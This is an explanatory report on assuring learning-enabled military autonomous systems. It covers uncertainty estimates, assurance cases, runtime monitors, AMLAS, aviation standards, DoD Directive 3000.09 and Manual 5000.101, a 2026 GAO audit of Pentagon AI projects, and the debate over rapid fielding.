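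Repeated sampling can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. In one comparison, Ren and colleagues gave a language model 20 different prompts for the same decision, and in some scenarios it never chose the right option. Testers could collect 500 images that a model gets wrong, including soldiers lying under nets, and ask the model about each one 20 times in different words. If all 20 answers give the same wrong answer for 200 of the images, semantic entropy will miss at least 40% of the 500 errors, whatever its threshold. Repeating the test with a thermal camera or a model trained on different data would show how many of the 200 an independent check can catch.

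Asking a person for help requires a working radio link. In the kitchen task, KnowNo's plans were right 87% of the time with help, while always taking the model's first choice was right 62% of the time. If the link is down half the time and the robot then takes its first choice, about 0.5 × 87% + 0.5 × 62%, or 74.5%, of plans will be right, short of the 85% target. If it waits instead, about two thirds of its tasks stall whenever the link is down. The real result could be worse, since an enemy is likely to jam the link when the vehicle most needs help. A field trial could cut the link at those moments and compare guessing, waiting and turning back by the number of missions completed and people endangered. It should also record how often tired operators supervising several vehicles give the wrong answer, because KnowNo's guarantee assumes their answers are always right.

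## How can proofs, tests and uncertainty estimates be combined into one argument?

KnowNo's guarantee for a robot's plans assumes that the operator's answers are right, and every other result described so far also has assumptions. Anyone deciding whether to field a vehicle needs to judge all these results together. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers start with a top claim and break it into sub-claims until each is specific enough for a test, proof or measurement to support it, recording their assumptions as they go. If the top claim is about safety, people usually call the argument a safety case.

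*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) explains that evidence can come from development, acquisition and use in the field, but that no framework exists for comparing how thorough or effective the newer techniques are.

### A case for the supply vehicle

Let the top claim be that, on dry gravel tracks in daylight and at up to 8 metres per second, the supply vehicle stops before it hits a person. The imaginary evidence has four parts:

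- **Proof:** if the vehicle starts to react when the person is more than 12 metres away, it stops in time. This assumes a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared.
- **Test:** the vehicle stopped for a dummy on all 299 test journeys, so engineers have 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of such journeys.
- **Uncertainty estimate:** conformal prediction gives a set of labels that includes "person" for 99% of people, provided the images resemble the calibration images. The vehicle brakes whenever the set includes "person".
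- **Runtime monitor:** a separate program stops the vehicle if the camera images differ too much from the calibration images.

Each pair needs an assumption to connect it.

| Pair | Assumption that links them |
|---|---|
| Proof and test | The brakes and the ground are as good in use as on the test journeys |
| Proof and uncertainty estimate | The label set includes "person" while the person is still more than 12 metres away |
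| Proof and monitor | The monitor's stop command takes effect within 0.5 seconds |
| Test and uncertainty estimate | The detector responds to the dummy as it does to a real person |
| Test and monitor | The monitor has the same settings in use as on the test journeys |
| Uncertainty estimate and monitor | The monitor reacts to any change that would reduce the 99% coverage |

The last assumption can fail when a soldier lies down on familiar gravel. Most of the image is ordinary, so the monitor may not react. If the label set contains only "no person", the vehicle doesn't brake, and the proof doesn't apply. The vehicle can then hit him even if all four pieces of evidence are correct. Writing the assumption down doesn't prevent this, but it gives testers a reason to include a dummy lying flat.

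### How confidence shrinks

Suppose the argument needs three assumptions, and engineers have 95% confidence in each. Each may then fail 5% of the time. In the worst case the failures never coincide, so at least one assumption fails 15% of the time, and all three hold only

1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 85% of the time.

Suppose an argument rests on three assumptions, each with a 95% chance of holding. The chance that all three hold is 85.7% (0.95³) if their failures are independent, and 95% if they always fail together. Engineers who don't know how the failures are related can guarantee only that the chance is at least 85%.

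The loss of confidence grows with the number of assumptions. With 20 assumptions at 95% confidence each, the guaranteed minimum confidence that all of them hold is zero. If the assumptions are independent, the confidence that all hold is 36%. To guarantee at least 95% overall, engineers would need 99.75% confidence in each assumption. These figures measure only confidence that the argument applies. The vehicle may still stop for some other reason if an assumption fails.

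Real evidence is harder to combine because the percentages mean different things. The test gives 95% confidence in a failure rate per journey, while conformal prediction gives 99% coverage per image, so the product of 0.95 and 0.99 has no clear meaning. The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems but acknowledges that overall confidence is hard to assess, especially when parts of the argument are subjective judgements.

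### Several monitors, one number

A vehicle can check some assumptions as it drives. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine such checks in three steps. They first prove that a system is safe if certain assumptions hold, for example that it starts in a verified region and moves as the model predicts. They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that the assumption holds, and calibrate that estimate on recorded runs. Finally, they combine the estimates into one.

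If the proof needs both assumptions, the simplest way to combine their estimated probabilities is to multiply them. Estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.30, though the guaranteed minimum is 1 − 0.4 − 0.5, or 0.10. Averaging can be far too optimistic. Estimates of 1.0 and 0.2 average 0.6, but both assumptions can hold together at most 20% of the time.

Ruchkin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that both assumptions hold. If neither monitor's estimate is ever wrong by more than e, and the product of the two estimates (the combined confidence) is x, that probability is at least (x − e)², as long as x is greater than e. So when the combined confidence is 90% and e is 0.05, the probability may be as low as 0.85², or about 72%, even though both monitors are well calibrated. The proof covers only two monitors and assumes that, for any given combined confidence, the two assumptions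 hold or fail independently.

They tested the method in simulation on a car that must gain speed to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, in some runs with a stuck fin. The table shows how well each estimate predicted whether the system would stay safe or, for the car, reach the top in time. A ranking score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Estimate | Car: calibration error | Car: ranking | Underwater vehicle: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: ranking |
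|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.807 |

Multiplying cut the calibration error roughly in half for the car, but for the underwater vehicle it was hardly better than the first monitor alone. In the worst of ten confidence bands, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points for both vehicles. More cautious calibration removed this overstatement for the underwater vehicle but raised its overall calibration error to 0.31, and it barely changed the car's overstatement. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a number as an early warning, not as the final judgment on safety.

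### AMLAS

Most evidence comes from development, before any monitor runs. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) organises this evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a template argument with their own claims and evidence. They may need to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's emergency brake for pedestrians, reports 34 items of safety evidence. The Department of Defense also recommends AMLAS for autonomous systems with learned components.

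In the second stage, engineers turn a requirement on the component into one they can test on the model. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the component has to identify pedestrians at a crossing in their correct position from 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a rule that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A model that misses the pedestrian and draws no box also satisfies this rule, so engineers need another requirement for misses.

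AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its argument rests on the stated assumption that the component's safety requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole vehicle must prove. If the vehicle's engineers never considered people lying down, the component's safety case can be complete and the vehicle still dangerous. AMLAS also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. It fits a pre-trained multimodal model poorly because its data stage requires engineers to specify and validate training data that often belong to another company.

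### The aviation standard

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a civil aviation standard for learned components, which will go alongside DO-178C, the guidance for conventional software. The document, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator, gave a target date of June 2026. At the time of the presentation, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026, with supporting reports to follow in mid-2027.

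According to the presentation, which describes the seventh draft, the first edition will cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft but only supervised models that stop learning before deployment. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The draft goes no higher than level C, so developers can't use it for the two most critical levels, A and B. It also leaves out information security and human factors.

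Within those limits, the draft treats a model and the data processing it needs as a single unit, so engineers can keep their existing standards for everything around it. A deployed model counts as ordinary software, which is qualified if it is correct and not otherwise. "Correct" here means that the errors stay within agreed thresholds, so a detector that misses 0.7% of people can be correct if the thresholds allow that rate.

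If armed forces applied the same scale to the supply vehicle, failing to stop for a person would probably rank above level C. In principle, a conventional monitor that prevents the collision could make a detector failure less serious and bring the detector within scope. A vision-language-action model would be harder to bring within scope because its developers usually train it on far more than labelled examples.

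European regulation is at a similar stage. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the European aviation regulator published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and has not yet responded to comments on them. The proposed rules cover AI that assists or cooperates with people. In June 2026 the regulator extended its separate concept paper to reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

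### Sandia's maturity levels

Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, propose grading the evidence instead. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. Their framework would score each aspect of trustworthiness, such as robustness or privacy, at each stage of development. Their example scale for robustness has five levels:

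1. Informal claims after limited testing
2. Documented tests of the identified operating conditions
3. Systematic tests, guided by measurements, with numerical limits on performance
4. Statistical guarantees, such as conformal prediction, with monitoring in operation
5. Mathematical proofs about components that together guarantee properties of the whole system

The scale ranks evidence by type, but how much the evidence covers is at least as important. A statistical test on varied real images may be more useful than a proof about tiny changes to a few of them. No vehicle that steers by camera could justifiably be rated level 5 today, because the proof would rest on an unproved model of the camera. Level 4 is more realistic, though its guarantee weakens when conditions change.

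The proposal's case study is a system that detects drones in images. A program generates synthetic pictures in which engineers control the drone's type and size, the terrain, the weather and distractions such as birds. The engineers use an ensemble of networks to measure uncertainty, generate more pictures like those with the highest uncertainty, retrain the networks and measure again.

So far, Darling and colleagues report only that the model is less likely to be right when its uncertainty is high, and they give no figures. They haven't yet determined which features cause the uncertainty or how high it should be before the system alerts someone. The loop will also tend to miss errors that all the networks make with high confidence, because it looks for more pictures where uncertainty is high.

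### When the model changes

Each time engineers repeat that loop, they produce a new model, and some of the old evidence no longer applies. For the supply vehicle, the braking proof still holds because it doesn't depend on the detector's weights, but engineers must check that the new detector responds within 0.5 seconds. The 299 successful journeys don't count as evidence for the new detector, although any braking measurements from them are still valid. Engineers must also recalculate the conformal threshold, and they can reuse the old calibration images only if none of them influenced the retraining. If the monitor uses the detector's internal features, they must recalibrate it too.

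Regression testing means running old tests on a new version to see whether anything that used to work has broken. Suppose the old detector missed 70 of 10,000 people and the new one misses 60. The new detector may find 50 people the old one missed but miss 40 the old one found. If all 40 are people at dusk, the vehicle has become more dangerous on evening runs. Engineers therefore need to compare the two versions image by image and condition by condition.

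Replaying recorded images takes little effort, but it tests only the detector, not the closed loop, so engineers must repeat some journeys on a real track. They also need to hold back some test images, because an inadequate detector can pass by luck if they test enough versions. If each of 20 inadequate versions has a 5% chance of passing, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

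An armed force can reduce the work by agreeing in advance which changes it will allow. For example, engineers might be allowed to retrain the detector on new images from the same camera, provided the retrained detector passes fixed tests in every condition. A new camera, a higher speed or a new theatre would require a new review of the whole case. (Legal duties to retest are separate.) The Department of Defense also recommends isolating critical code, so that changes to other software need less testing. This helps when programmers update a map display, but not when they retrain the person detector, which is critical.

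Change is harder to limit when a vendor replaces a pre-trained model, because the engineers may not know what is different. The evidence most likely to still apply is a guarantee that holds for any output the model could produce, such as FEARL's proof about the small network that chooses the final action.

### Arguing for a decision already made

An assurance case can become a justification for a decision its writers have already made. Hawkins and colleagues use a definition that requires a "compelling" case that a system is safe, so the people who write one set out to persuade. They may also work for the programme that needs approval by a certain date. When they find a gap, the easiest way to close it is to write an assumption. The US Army believed that Patriot operators would compensate for the software's mistakes. That assumption would have looked reasonable in an assurance case, but Hawley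 found that nobody had tested it.

The Army relied on this assumption without an assurance case, and people make the same assumptions when they approve a system based on test reports. A written argument at least makes the assumptions easier to find, but that helps only if someone looks for them and has the power to object.

Another reply is to include the counter-evidence in the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes templates for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. Its developers looked for defeaters in two workshops with participants from the UK Ministry of Defence and its research laboratory and outside experts from the United States and Germany. The US Department of Defense also advises engineers to record defeaters and the answers to them.

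A defeater for the claim that the supply vehicle's label sets include 99% of people might be "the calibration images show nobody lying down". Engineers could answer it by collecting images of people lying down and recalibrating. If they can't, they should narrow the top claim, for example to tracks that troops have cleared of people. Writing "operators will warn soldiers to stand up" would only replace the defeater with another untested assumption.

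Defeaters can also become a formality if the authors choose weak ones and answer them all. The challengers should therefore report to someone outside the programme, have access to the raw data and be able to order their own tests. It would also help to agree before testing which results would stop the vehicle from being fielded. Even independent challengers can overlook the same things as the authors, and their work takes time and money. An armed force could judge whether that work is worthwhile by recording how often the challengers' objections led to a new test, a narrower claim or a refusal.

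## What must be shown before fielding, and is it being shown?

An independent challenger can stop a system with a weak assurance case only if the rules let someone refuse to field it. For autonomous weapons in the United States, those rules are mainly in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which binds the whole department and applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department buys them.

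### "Sufficient confidence"

The directive requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training and doctrine, these must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts and is robust enough to minimise failures. The weapon must also complete each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop the engagement or get the operator's input.

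In the 2012 version of the directive, such measures had to "ensure" these results. No finite test can ensure that a weapon will work against a countermeasure the enemy hasn't invented yet, so the 2023 wording is more realistic. It is also weaker, because the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient. (The older verb survives in the section on testing, whose stated purpose is still to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.)

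The directive sets no numerical threshold. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". In its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives.

If the supply vehicle carried a weapon, it would come under the directive. A reviewer could then accept the 299 failure-free journeys that support a failure rate below 1%, or ask for the 2,995 that support one below 0.1%. Either decision would be consistent with the directive.

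### Two reviews and four exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

At the first review, the officials check the design and the test plans. At the second, they check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that lawyers have completed their review. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs and use, which in effect means watching for distribution shift.

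The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and engage only equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

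Patriot would probably qualify for the second exemption, because its intended targets are missiles and its operators can intervene. It still killed three aircrew in 2003. An exempt weapon must go through the same verification and testing as any other, but the senior officials don't have to examine the results.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the review. The waiver clause doesn't mention the section on testing, so on a plain reading an urgently needed weapon must still be tested. "Fielding" includes putting a prototype into operational use, so an armed force can't avoid the review by calling a weapon a prototype and sending it into combat. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding.

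### Correcting a weapon quickly

The directive requires evidence that developers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. It also requires appropriate testing after each change to confirm that critical safety features haven't degraded. These requirements conflict. Engineers might retrain the supply vehicle's detector overnight, but repeating the 299 journeys at ten a day would take another 30 days.

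The directive partly resolves this by calling for automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. A runtime monitor also helps, because its proof still holds after retraining.

Testers must look for new "operating states" after a change and test each one as the director of operational testing requires. This rule suits hand-written software better than a neural network. The supply vehicle's states might be driving, braking and waiting. Retraining the detector adds no new state, but it changes which images make the vehicle brake, so testers who examined only new states would miss the change.

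### A manual that stops at supervised learning

DoD Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets out the procedures for operational testing and is also binding. Unlike the directive, it covers unarmed systems such as the supply vehicle, provided the department buys them through its acquisition system.

The manual requires independent test data that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see, so they can't tune version after version until one passes. The test data must include examples unlike the training data, so testers could add soldiers lying on the track. But it must also use existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning. If nobody lies down in those scenarios, testers may not think to add such examples.

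Testers must evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and account for the effects of compressing it to fit the vehicle's hardware. They must also allow for differences between models trained on the same data. The manual refers to performance metrics that each programme defines in its own requirements, so a programme with lenient requirements can meet them more easily.

The manual's largest gap is that it concentrates on supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The department intends to add them when test procedures mature. For now, the manual covers a detector trained on labelled images of people, but not a language model that plans the vehicle's route or an agent that learned to fly by trial and error. If one of the excluded systems controls a weapon, the directive still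 requires rigorous testing, but the manual doesn't explain how to do it.

Two guidebooks on developmental testing followed in 2025, one in February for AI-enabled systems and one in September for autonomous systems. They give engineers much more technical help, including the advice on assurance cases, but a programme doesn't have to follow them.

| Document | Binding? | Covers | Numerical threshold |
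|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | None |
| Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Yes | AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mainly those using supervised learning | Refers to each programme's requirements |
| Guidebooks (February and September 2025) | No | Developmental testing | Can't impose one |

The department also has six "Responsible AI" tenets, set out in a 2021 memorandum, that stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's review of them, told NPR that the memorandum is not a department instruction, although the department has signalled that people should implement it.

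### Revision and the rules in Europe

The 2023 directive was apparently still in force in July 2026, when Tan argued that the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons needed an update. More change is likely because a presidential memorandum from June orders the defence secretary to update department policy, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). The memorandum also tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster and calls for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable.

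The April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine acknowledges, according to NDTV, that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't provide them.

Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that the ministry's staff must follow. It applies to AI across defence, not only to weapons, so it would cover a British supply vehicle. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for AI, which makes it easier to find out who accepted a risk.

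European rules are looser. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) offers non-binding advice. NATO members agreed in 2021 on principles for responsible use of AI, including reliability and traceability, but testers can't determine from a principle such as reliability how many failures to allow.

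### Ten projects under audit

The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports 378 AI use cases across the Pentagon as of February 2026, including Maven, which finds objects in imagery and video. Officials thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

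The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025, asking each about one project. Six respondents had identified operational risks and four had not. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets.

The four projects that identified no risks may be more worrying than the six that did, since engineers can't reduce a risk they haven't looked for. However, Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage. The auditors also warned that their ten cases don't represent the whole department. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, three "don't knows" would put the true share between about 7% and 65%. The answers are about procedures, not how often any of the systems is wrong.

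Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to provide for monitoring of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A project that includes such a weapon will therefore have to replace "don't know" with a monitoring plan before fielding.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned summary of the audit, says the Air Force complained that outside companies' proprietary models were not transparent about their data and algorithms. If that is right, it will be hard for these models to meet the directive's requirement that relevant staff be able to audit and explain technologies and data sources.

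### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon office that supports Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, four parts of the department had problems that closer collaboration might have eased.

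As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's Responsible AI plan were unfinished. Officials who review an autonomous weapon before fielding have to verify that its use of AI is consistent with that plan, but for almost half of the tasks, they may not yet have the tools or guidance the plan was supposed to produce. The department accepted the auditors' recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but NPR reported that it hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

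The independent office for operational testing has also shrunk. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46, saying some of its work was redundant. Under Directive 3000.09, this office oversees standards for realistic testing, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. It also wrote Manual 5000.101, so it has to produce the missing procedures for generative AI and reinforcement learning with about half as many people.

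Deadlines have become shorter. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board might therefore be able to waive parts of directives and manuals, but it can't waive the operational testing that Congress requires for major programmes.

The 30-day goal is less alarming for office software than for a vehicle. A new model that summarises documents can be useful while staff are still finding its faults. If a new model drives the supply vehicle, 30 days is barely enough for the 299 journeys and would leave no time to investigate a failure.

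### What went wrong with the drone boats

People often cite the US Navy's 2025 drone-boat tests as a warning about autonomy. Reuters reported in August that during a test off California, one boat stalled and another hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea.

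Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. None of the reported causes was a wrong decision by a trained network. A simple interlock that disables the engine during a tow might have stopped the towed boat from accelerating, but a better person detector, or a proof about one, would not have.

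Trials are meant to find such faults, as supporters of rapid testing can fairly point out. But when the fault is in the connection between two pieces of software, engineers can often find it at the dock, without a captain in the support boat. The accidents are therefore better evidence for testing the parts together, as the manual requires, than for or against machine learning.

### The case for faster trials

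Hegseth's argument for speed is mainly strategic. In a January speech quoted by NPR, he called staffing and committee cycles of months and years unacceptable, and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The revised targeting doctrine similarly suggests that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. Both arguments are forecasts about what enemies will do, and neither is evidence that a particular American system works.

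Rapid trials can also produce better evidence. Suppose a fault causes the supply vehicle to fail in one journey in 100. A careful test of 50 journeys has only a 39% chance of revealing it. If ten units each run 30 journeys in different places, the chance is 95%, and the units may encounter conditions that nobody at the test range considered. The X-62A programme, whose team often changed the learned agents overnight, showed that fast trials can be reasonably safe with an independent protective system. Long testing does not guarantee safety either. Patriot's pre-war tests revealed its misclassifications, but the Army fielded it anyway.

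This advantage shrinks if developers keep changing the software. If they release a new version after every 30 journeys, the 300 journeys cover ten versions. Even if the last version completes all 30 of its journeys, that supports only a claim that it fails on less than 9.5% of journeys. Rapid trials are good for finding faults but much less useful for showing that the current version has few left.

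Similarly, a competition can suggest which vehicle is better without showing that it is good enough to field. If one company's vehicle fails 8 of 20 runs and another's fails 2, the second is probably better, but its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

Combat tests a system against real enemies and in real weather, but often leaves no reliable record of whether its decisions were correct. Suppose a drone carries out 100 attacks, and troops can inspect 60 of the targets afterwards. If 57 of those were correct, the drone appears to be right 95% of the time. If it was right in half of the other 40 attacks, the true figure is 77%. Targets that the drone never detected may leave no record at all.

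### The case that evaluation is falling behind

The critics' best evidence is administrative and consists of the vacant posts, the lapsed council and the unfinished plan. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, quoted by Military Times, connects this evidence to performance, arguing that responsible AI should mean the same thing as operationally effective AI and that commanders can't exercise proper judgement over a system unless testing has established its limits. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 also warned that AI may select targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

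This evidence shows that the department has less capacity to check its systems than it planned, but not that the systems fail more often as a result. A well-run project could test thoroughly without help from the Responsible AI office. Either side could strengthen its case by publishing failure rates for fielded systems, along with the number of attempts and the conditions, although secrecy would limit how much it could release.

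Members of Congress from both parties have raised concerns. Don Bacon, a Republican representative, complained in May 2025 that the department often leaves it unclear who is responsible for what. In September 2026, the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that recent events suggested agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. Coons and Reed had introduced a bill on military AI in June. Unlike the tenets, a statute would bind the department, and the new waiver board couldn't set it aside.

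The next test of these positions is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that he had already ordered a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for the command to start work by 1 October 2027. The command's stated mission is to build up uncrewed forces rapidly and cheaply. The early milestones Vincent lists cover guidance, careers, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

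The planners were due to discuss the command's proposed authorities with Congress by the end of December 2026. Creating a new combatant command of this kind requires legislation, so Congress could insist on test staff and published standards in return. Its leverage is limited because, according to the planning memo, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress doesn't act.
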